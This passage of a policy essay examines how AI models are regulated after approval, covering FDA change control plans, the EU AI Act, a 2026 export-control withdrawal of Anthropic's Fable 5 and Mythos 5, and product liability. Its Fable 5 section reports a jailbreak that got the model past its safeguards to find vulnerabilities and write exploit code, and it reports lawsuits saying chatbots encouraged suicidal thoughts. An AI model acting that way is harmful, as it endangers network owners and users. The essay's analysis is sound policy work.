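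The 2% figure does not prove that regulation was the main cause, because many of the devices had been on sale for only a few years and may not have needed retraining yet. It is also weak evidence of whether plans work, because the FDA had not yet finalised its guidance. A better test would be whether devices with plans are updated more often and stay accurate for longer than similar devices without them.

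Outsiders can learn something about individual plans, because the FDA wants each device's public summary to describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance required. But companies may leave out trade secrets, and the quality of a plan depends on details such as which patients' images are used in the tests. González and colleagues note that the rules do not define what counts as better or worse performance. A new version might catch more misplaced tubes overall but fewer in children. The manufacturer has to propose in advance how to handle such a result, and the FDA has to notice if the proposal is too lenient.

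The approach is spreading beyond AI and the United States. The FDA has drafted guidance, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, that covers devices with or without AI. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for countries that want to adopt such plans.

### Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act

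The European Union's AI Act allows some changes to a high-risk AI system, a category that includes much medical software, to be assessed in advance. The provider must have the system assessed against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after any substantial modification. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

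The X-ray classifier does not obviously fit that wording, because it stays the same until the company's staff retrain it. Planned retraining probably still does not count as a substantial modification, because the Act's general definition of that term excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment. The FDA's guidance avoids the problem by expressly covering both automatic and manual updates.

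A bigger difference is who checks the plan. The FDA reviews every plan. In Europe an outside body assesses most medical AI, but for many other high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider may carry out the assessment itself. It could then write a generous plan for future changes and approve it itself. Article 43(4) would save that provider some paperwork without giving the public much assurance about the updates.

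Medical device manufacturers have to follow Europe's medical device law as well as the AI Act. González and colleagues say the stricter law applies where the two conflict, so a change that is exempt under the AI Act might still need review under the device law.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems start later. The duties for AI in medical devices were originally due to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. Under either schedule, Article 43(4) does not yet apply to the X-ray classifier.

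### Could a general-purpose model have a plan?

The X-ray plan works because the software has one task, experts can judge whether its answers are right, and the company can count the errors. A general-purpose model may write a contract, explain a diagnosis and repair a website. People disagree about what a good answer is for many of its tasks.

The FDA has begun to consider this problem for medical products built on generative AI, which produces text or images. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) summarises a discussion paper the agency published in August 2026. Such products may accept open-ended questions, perform several subtasks and give different answers to similar prompts. They may also change when the developer of the underlying model updates it. The developer is often a different company, which has not agreed to the device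 manufacturer's plan and may not tell the manufacturer exactly what it changed.

The FDA does not intend to approve the underlying model. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a model developer could give the agency a file on its model, but this would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each device manufacturer would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. The discussion paper is not policy, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that it drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. The FDA also has little experience with generative AI. According to MedTech Dive, it has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

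A developer could try to make up for the lack of a single task by testing many. Suppose that its plan allows an update only if the new model is not significantly worse on any of 200 tests, and that each test has a 5% chance of showing a false decline. Even if the update changed nothing, about ten tests would show a decline. If the tests were independent, the chance of passing all 200 would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000. The developer would therefore have to tolerate some declines, and might accept a real one. The tests might also miss the damage, as tests of code quality alone would have missed it in the version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code.

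A plan for a general-purpose model would also need to set maximums, not just minimums, for what the model can do. The X-ray software's plan sets a minimum performance and needs no maximum, because no one is worse off if the software catches more misplaced tubes than expected. But a general-purpose model that gets better at chemistry may become more useful to someone making a weapon. Developers also cannot reliably predict which new abilities a round of training will produce.

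In the FDA's intensive care example, the company retrained its alarm software to improve it and found that it could also predict instability. The FDA could control this new ability by limiting what the company claimed for the product, because hospitals buy medical devices for stated purposes. But chatbot users try things out for themselves, so a new ability matters even if the developer doesn't advertise it.

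Plans could still work for narrower products built on general-purpose models. A hospital might use such a product only to summarise discharge letters, with doctors marking a sample of summaries for errors. The plan could let the hospital's supplier edit the system instructions every week, as long as each version passed the same test. This would solve much of the problem of approving instructions word for word. Approval would also depend on a change's effects, whereas the EU's one-third rule is based on the amount of computing used. If another company supplied the model, the contract would have to guarantee a fixed version, or at least enough notice to test the new one.

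A plan for changes to the model itself could cover a few safety properties, such as how often the model helps with requests for dangerous biological information. A developer might get advance permission for updates that keep this rate below a set limit on questions the developer has never seen. This would help with routine updates, but a regulator should not treat it as approval of everything else the new model can do.

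### Dynamic certification

A change control plan lets the product change but keeps its permitted use fixed. Bakirtzis and colleagues propose dynamic certification for robots and drones, in which the regulator also widens or narrows the permitted uses as it sees how the system performs.

Their example of a delivery robot shows how this would work. The designers first write down how the robot should behave, including when goals conflict, such as delivering quickly and moving slowly through crowds. They test it in a simulator and then in a closed-off area, where they deliberately create situations where it is likely to fail. The robot goes onto real streets only after these tests. The regulator would set the performance needed to move to the next stage and the results that would send the robot back.

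Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this to medicine, where regulators usually approve a new drug for a narrow use and extend the approval as evidence of safety grows. They think this approach suits systems whose safety nobody can guarantee in advance. General-purpose models are such systems. A hospital could first let a model draft replies to patients for a nurse to check, and later let it send appointment reminders unchecked if the nurses had found few errors. The regulator would not have to decide at the outset whether the model was safe for every use.

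According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about generative AI medical devices before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Patients could get useful products sooner, but the first to use them would face more risk from undiscovered faults.

Monitoring is slow to reveal rare harms. To be 95% confident that a model makes a serious error in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, somebody has to check about 30,000 uses and find no serious errors. This is feasible for the X-ray software because a radiologist reads every image anyway. It is much harder for a chatbot because users often don't know that an answer was wrong. If the developer replaces the model every two months, the count arguably has to start again each time.

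A good record in one setting is also limited evidence about the next. Thousands of safe daytime drone flights over farmland are little evidence of how well the drone will avoid cables at night. The regulator must still judge each step in advance, though each step is a smaller change than approving every use at once.

Companies that do their own monitoring have a reason to overlook bad results, since they could lose their permissions by reporting them. Customers may also resist the withdrawal of a permission. If a hospital has cut staff because a model handles its routine letters, it would have no one to write them. The regulator could require the hospital to keep a fallback, but that would reduce the savings.

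Dynamic certification would also need a regulator that works without interruption. During NIOSH's six-week halt in 2025, the approved masks stayed the same. But AI systems could change during such a halt, and they would keep their existing permissions even if their performance got worse, unless the rules made those permissions expire automatically.

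## What happens to a released AI model when the safety threshold moves?

A developer can lose the right to offer an unchanged AI model if a regulator decides to accept less risk or a better test shows that the model can do more than anyone thought. The closest real case came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models three days after releasing them.

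### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

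The government's letter arrived at 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who ran a script to detect when access ended, lost Fable 5 at 9:59pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

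The department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

The letter did not explain the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Kessler said only that the decision rested on the government's "evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according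 to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to slow attackers. But the government could reasonably have worried more about the safeguards than about that one piece of code, because a jailbreak that unlocks a minor task may lead to one that unlocks a serious task. Anthropic said that nobody had found a jailbreak of that broader kind by 30 June.

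### Did the limit move, or only the evidence?

When OSHA lowered the asbestos limit in 1986, it published the old and new limits and its reasons for the change, so anyone could see that the limit, not the mask, had changed. The Commerce Department had not published any limit that Fable 5 could have exceeded.

US government staff had helped test the model's safeguards before release, and Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were probably unavoidable. If officials accepted that risk on 9 June and rejected it on 12 June, they had moved the limit. If they had never accepted it, the Amazon report was new evidence that the model fell short. Anthropic took the first view and argued that the same standard, applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

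The difference between a new limit and new evidence matters to anyone who wants approval to protect a product. A manufacturer can redesign the product to meet a new limit, and can respond to new evidence by correcting the fault or disputing the evidence. Anthropic had to negotiate without knowing whether it faced a new limit or new evidence.

### How the models came back, and who paid

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these organisations. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review of the national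 security concerns. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

Meanwhile, the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing.

Anthropic made its product available again in 19 days by changing a filter around the model. 3M had no such option in 1986, because OSHA had excluded disposable masks as a class. The speed of such a fix is an advantage of AI, but it also meant that customers got back a product slightly different from the one they had tested. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

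Customers bore much of the loss. People who subscribed for Fable 5 had it for three days, then lost access for nearly three weeks. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, and noted that standard business contracts do not usually cover government-ordered suspensions. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they now needed to check the nationality of people using their AI tools.

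Much of this loss came from the choice of legal tool. The 1986 rule barred only one use of the mask. The June order restricted who could use the model, rather than how, so a foreign accountant who used it for spreadsheets lost access because of a concern about hacking. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign users.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Export law traditionally covers things that cross a border, but a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's computers while customers abroad send it questions. Reddie explains that the government can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export". It is disputed whether letting someone question a hosted model counts as sharing the technology with them.

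### A licensing system with an unpublished threshold

Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to let the government examine advanced models before release. The final version gave the government up to 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an early draft. According to an analysis in Lawfare, some critics of the draft had feared that voluntary review would become mandatory licensing. The signed order therefore stated that nothing in it authorised a mandatory licence.

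On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a general release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the scheme is voluntary in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, reaches the same conclusion. Kessler came close to confirming it when a congressman asked him what would make the next company come forward, and he answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal".

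The administration reportedly finished the scheme's rules in August but did not publish them. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) could not establish who was allowed to read the rules or which models they covered. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers.

Keeping the threshold secret has a purpose, because a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help people misuse a model. An agency that acts by private letter can also move much faster than OSHA, which has to propose a rule and invite comments. But a developer cannot design a model to meet a threshold it has not seen, and customers cannot tell whether a model passed. Outsiders also cannot check whether the government treats rival companies alike, which is a serious concern when the Defense Department is in a separate legal fight with one of them.

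Court review of export decisions is also weaker. Anyone harmed by OSHA's 1986 rule had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies.

### The EU's threshold for systemic risk

The European Union sets its threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The model's provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

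The same article requires the European Commission to change the threshold when technology makes it out of date. The Commission can do this without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period either can extend by another three. The Commission might lower the threshold because better training methods produce the same abilities with less computation, or raise it because it now covers many ordinary models.

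Suppose a company released a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, and the Commission then lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24. The model would now exceed the threshold even though it had not changed, and the company could not bring it back under because the training was already done. The company would have two weeks to notify the Commission, and could argue that the model posed no systemic risk despite the amount of computation used to train it.

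Crossing the threshold has much milder consequences than those for the 8710 or Fable 5, because the model can stay on the market while its provider takes on the extra duties. Those duties are hardest to meet when the provider has already published the model's weights, because the provider cannot add safeguards to other people's copies.

The Act gives older models a transition period, but it is tied to when the law began, not to later changes in the threshold. Under Article 111, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models released after that cutoff get no transition period. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines say that providers need not retrain the older models where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. If the Commission lowered the threshold, it would have to decide whether to include a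 similar transition period.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can evaluate a model itself, including through access to the source code, and can require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring any of these measures, the Commission may open a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer binding commitments. Anthropic and the US Commerce Department did roughly the same in June, but their talks came after the withdrawal.

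### How quickly a test goes out of date

Regulators may also change how they measure a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the models try to break into. The institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. On average, GPT-4o (2024) completed 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8 with the same budget.

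None of the models in that study finished the range, but Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, did so in April 2026.

Nobody defends these simulated networks, so a real attack on a well-defended company would be harder. But once the best models can all complete a simulated attack, the test no longer distinguishes between them. NIOSH's silica dust test had the same problem. NIOSH kept that test for decades, while models went from completing fewer than two of the 32 steps to completing all of them in about two years.

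A regulator that had set its limit at "cannot complete the 32-step network" would have needed a new test in April. It would then have had to decide what to do about models already on the market that it had never run on the new test.

### When an unchanged model scores higher

The institute's researchers also showed that a model's score depends on how many tokens the tester lets it use to write out its reasoning and commands as it works through a range. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million took no special skill, yet the same models performed up to 59% better, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

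Suppose that a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 12 steps on average. With the smaller budget, a model that completes 9.8 steps is below the limit. If the larger budget improves its score by the full 59%, the result is:

9.8 × 1.59 = about 15.6 steps

The same model is now well over the limit, although the regulator has not tightened the limit and the developer has done nothing. A certificate that said "below 12 steps" would be misleading unless it also stated the token budget and the tools the tester allowed.

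Fixing the test budget would make scores comparable, but it would not keep the danger constant. If the price of tokens halves, an attacker with the same money can run the model for twice as long. A regulator who wants the limit to reflect what attackers can afford has to raise the test budget as prices fall, and some released models will then fail a test they once passed.

When a technique raises a released model's score in the laboratory, its users may have access to that technique the same day. Masks do not become leakier when NIOSH improves its test, so the case for a long transition, like the one NIOSH gave old masks in 1995, is weaker for models.

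### What developers promise about models already released

The leading developers' own safety policies set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each threshold. These policies cover new models in much more detail than released ones.

Anthropic's 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy* addressed better testing by calling for a new full assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Under the policy, if a released model turned out to need safeguards that the company could not provide, even temporarily, the company would withdraw it and offer a less capable one. But Anthropic had written the policy for itself and could change it, and in February 2026 it adopted a new version with looser commitments.

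The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said that the company would update the safety argument for a released model as its understanding of the threats changed, and might update the safeguards too. This is the clearest commitment of the three to reassess models after release, though it set no deadline.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 required a new review of an existing model when the company significantly changed how it offered the model, for example by allowing fine-tuning. It did not list a change to the safety threshold as a reason for review. The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on conditions that included announcing the change publicly. A company's threshold can therefore move because of competition as well as new evidence about danger,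 whereas dustier conditions at a foreign factory would not have led OSHA to raise its asbestos limit.

Outside auditors could make changes to the threshold harder to overlook. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse when a key assumption fails, and these could list the threshold as one such assumption. Saparning would record on each certificate which version of the rules the authority had applied, so a hospital could see that its model had passed under the 2026 threshold, not the 2027 one. Both ideas require someone to publish the threshold.

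### Patching, withdrawal and recall

What an authority can do after moving a threshold depends on who has the product.

| | Respirator | Hosted AI model | Open-weight AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main remedy | OSHA bars a particular use | The developer patches, restricts or withdraws the model | Websites stop offering the weights, and cloud companies stop running them |
| Time to take effect | As long as employers take to replace their masks | Hours | Hours on those services, never for private copies |
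| What is left afterwards | Masks in storerooms, still lawful for other dusts | The developer's own copy, and any that someone has stolen | Every copy that people have downloaded |

Anthropic's shutdown shows that a developer can withdraw a model completely, whereas no employer could have collected every 8710 respirator in the country in an evening. A developer can also add a classifier, like Anthropic's, to correct a fault without withdrawing the model.

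None of this works once people have downloaded the weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that the developer has then lost control, but export controls can still help if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Many users rent the expensive computers that the most capable models need, and a government could order the rental companies to stop running a particular model. This would stop a small business more easily than a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

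According to Reddie, open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. Fable 5 was easy to withdraw, so the government withdrew it, although Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit code. A threshold that regulators can enforce only against hosted models gives developers a reason to publish their weights.

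It would therefore make sense to set a higher bar for publishing a model's weights than for hosting the same model, because the regulator can no longer act on published copies if it later lowers the limit.

### Immediate effect or a transition period?

When NIOSH replaced its filter tests, it allowed respirators approved under the old tests to be sold for three more years, mainly to avoid a shortage. A mine without approved escape respirators might have had to stop work. Avoiding a shortage is a weaker reason to give most AI models the same extension. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, customers could go back to the company's older models the same evening.

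Advance notice can also be dangerous. A criminal who learned that a model would lose its hacking abilities in six months would have a reason to use them now, whereas notice that a respirator is going out of use creates no similar risk. Three years' notice is also too long when models can become too capable for a test in about two.

But immediate withdrawal helps only if it takes the dangerous ability away from the people who would misuse it. Going by Anthropic's tests, the June order did not do this, because other models could do the same work. CSIS's historical essay *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* treats controlling too much as no less harmful than controlling too little, although the damage is harder to explain.

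A regulator needs a way to tell which cases are urgent. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs, and how easily people can find it. The technique in the Amazon report would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests were right, and the company could then have had a week or two to fix the classifier while the model stayed online. A jailbreak that let beginners attack power grids would justify a shutdown within hours. A government laboratory should do the scoring, because the companies would be writing the scale used to judge their own products.

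If the threshold changes without an emergency, the regulator could let existing customers keep using the model for a few months for purposes unrelated to the danger. A hospital that uses a hosted model to summarise discharge letters gains nothing from losing access when the limit on hacking ability is lowered. NIOSH did something similar by letting employers use up masks they had already bought. But a stock of masks runs out, while a developer can serve any number of new users from one set of weights, so the exemption would have to name the customers and uses it covered.

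Emergency orders need limits. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model quickly, but wants the power to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. For example, an order could lapse after 30 days unless the agency published its reasons, leaving out the details of the jailbreak. Anthropic would still have lost Fable 5 on 12 June under such a rule, but it would have known what to fix.

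## Who would pay for harm done by an approved AI model?

If an approved AI model injured someone in the European Union, its developer would probably have to pay, as long as the developer still hosted the model and could have made it safer. In the United States, the injured person might first have to persuade a judge that the model is a product, and would then usually have to show that something was wrong with it when the developer released it. Approval would help the developer in both places, but mostly as evidence.

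### Do American courts treat AI models as products?

Product liability law developed around physical goods, and American courts have traditionally hesitated to apply strict liability to software. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a possible shift in a 2025 ruling by a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after the death of her 14-year-old son, who used its chatbots. The company argued that its app, Character.AI, was a service. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the court treated the app as a product because Garcia blamed its design for the harm.

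The court separated the app's design from the words it produced. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that Garcia could sue over the default settings, the way the app drew users back and the lack of safeguards, but that the ruling did not cover the ideas in individual messages. Design and content are hard to separate when a model gives bad advice. A claimant would do better to argue that the developer left out a safeguard than that a particular answer was wrong.

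The ruling only let the case continue. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

Other important rulings in 2026 have been procedural. In February, California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought a group of suits against OpenAI under common management. According to National Law Review, the claimants in the twelve cases say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without enough testing. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide, but the dispute was about a parallel case in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

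OpenAI still denies that ChatGPT is a product. It has taken that position in federal court in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. A state legislature could settle the matter. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has drafted a model state bill that declares the most advanced models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers.

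### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and its preamble says that the provider of an AI system should count as a manufacturer. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Models released earlier stay under the 1985 directive it replaces, though a substantial update after that date could bring the updated version under the new rules.

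Liability is strict, but the injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The damage can be death, injury, a medically recognised psychological illness, or the loss of private property or data. The Directive mostly excludes business losses. If an AI agent broke into a company's network and wiped its records, the company would have to rely on national law, because the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on AI liability in 2025.

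A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court would judge a respirator's safety as of the day the manufacturer put it on the market. But if a manufacturer keeps control of a product after that, the court judges its safety as of the moment that control ended. Control includes being able to supply software updates. A hosted model remains under the developer's control for as long as customers use it, so a court can ask whether the model was safe enough on the day it caused harm, not just on the day the regulator approved it.

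Under the Directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the product was probably sound when it went on sale and became defective later. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. It keeps the defence if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it. The Directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates, and an old version is not defective merely because a better one exists.

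Two other defences matter for an approved model.

A manufacturer is not liable for a defect caused by complying with legal requirements. Lawyers have generally read the similar defence in the 1985 directive as applying only when the law required the feature that caused the harm. Approval alone would rarely meet that test, because a regulator that accepts a developer's design has not required the developer to choose it.

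The other defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, even if the developer was unaware of it. While the manufacturer still controls the product, the standard also includes new discoveries. A developer might have used this defence in 2024 for the strange effects of fine-tuning a model on insecure code, but probably not after researchers published them in 2025. Member states may restrict the defence.

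Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others is treated as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set by EU or national safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee, and must also create or increase a danger. The modifier can avoid liability by showing that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect.

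A developer could still argue that a model's answers are information, not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. But harm from a chatbot's advice looks more like a fault in the software, because the chatbot generates the advice itself rather than carrying a columnist's words, and the developer decides what safeguards it has.

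### What a manufacturer owes after a sale in the United States

American courts generally judge a design as of the sale, but a manufacturer may have duties afterwards. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*' volume on products liability describes a duty to warn when a reasonable seller would do so. Four conditions have to hold:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
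- It can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of the danger.
- It can get a warning to them, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

Not every state recognises this duty, and the second and third conditions often defeat a claim over ordinary goods. 3M could not have traced everybody who had worn an 8710 by 1986. The developer of a hosted model usually knows each customer's account and can show a notice on screen the same day, so these conditions give it little protection. In a suit over the Florida shooting, OpenAI has denied that it had a duty to warn, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer could not make that argument about a fault it had found in its own tests.

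Section 11 is much more lenient about recalls. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or a government order specifically requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily, and then carries it out carelessly. Recalling every car that has a weak door hinge would be expensive, and judges are badly placed to decide when a recall is worthwhile. Updating a hosted model costs far less, but section 11 applies the same rule to both. A developer that warned its users and left the fault in place could therefore argue that it had done everything the Restatement required.

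### The bills in Congress and California

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would give people injured by AI systems a federal right to sue. They could sue over negligent design, poor warnings, broken promises about the product, or, under strict liability, a product that was unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. Anyone alleging a design defect would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed at that time.

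The bill defines design to include the choice of training data, any fine-tuning, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a developer could not escape a claim by saying it never intended the behaviour.

Approval would have much the same effect as it does under the Restatement. Breaking a safety regulation would establish that a product was defective, while complying with one would only be evidence that it wasn't. States could keep stronger protections. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. This rule would have helped the West Virginia miners who lost because they sued too late.

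The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft in early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

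Two other proposals focus on people who never used the model. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Third parties matter more with AI than with respirators, because an AI agent can harm a company that has never heard of the developer.

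None of these proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney proposed in 2025, would instead reward certification with protection from lawsuits. The state's attorney general would license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer whose model was certified when the injury happened would have a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025, and it would have to start again if it was still pending when the legislative session closed in August 2026.

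### A model approved in January and an injury in July

Suppose a regulator approves a general-purpose model in January 2027. To be approved, a model may give dangerous answers to at most 2% of a standard set of questions about medicines, and this model does so for 1.5%. In June the regulator lowers the limit to 0.5%. In July a user asks the model whether she can take two medicines together, follows its answer and suffers liver damage.

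The model is as good in July as it was in January, and only the accepted level of risk has changed, as with the asbestos limit in 1986. No general-purpose model has an approval like this in Europe or the United States, so the results below are predictions, and they assume that courts treat the model as a product.

| Variation | Who would probably pay under the EU Directive | Who would probably pay under current American law |
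|---|---|---|
| The developer may not change the model without permission | The developer, unless the permission rule itself kept the defect in place | Possibly nobody, if the developer warned users |
| The developer could have updated the model but did not | The developer | The developer if it gave no warning, and otherwise doubtful |
| A customer fine-tuned the model | The customer, often together with the developer | The customer, and perhaps the developer |
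| The weights are open | The company that built a product on them, and perhaps the developer | The company that built a product on them, and the developer only if it released a defective model in January |

Much would depend on whether the June limit applied to models already in use. If it did, the model broke a safety rule in July. A court applying the Directive would presume that it was defective, and the AI LEAD Act would treat it as defective for that risk. The bill's clause on broken regulations does not mention the time of sale, although its clause on design does. If the regulator gave existing models until the end of the year, the model still complied in July, but a European court could still consider the June decision when judging how much safety people were entitled to expect.

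The user would also have to prove that the defect caused her injury, since even a model that met the new limit would give some dangerous answers. Suppose that the developer could have offered a version that just met it and made fewer mistakes of the same kinds:

dangerous answers avoided: (1.5 − 0.5) ÷ 1.5 = about 67%

American courts generally ask whether the defect more likely than not caused the harm, and a 67% chance would meet that standard. If the regulator had lowered the limit only to 1%, the better version would have avoided a third of the dangerous answers, which would help the developer. But she may not need to rely on those overall figures, because her lawyers could put her question to both versions a thousand times and count the dangerous answers. Nobody could do that with a mask that a worker wore in 1975. The lawyers would need access to the old version, her conversation and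 the system instructions in force that day.

### If the developer may not change the model without permission

Suppose the developer applies on 1 June for approval to fix the model, and the regulator takes 65 days to decide, which is NIOSH's recent average. The decision comes on 5 August, after the injury.

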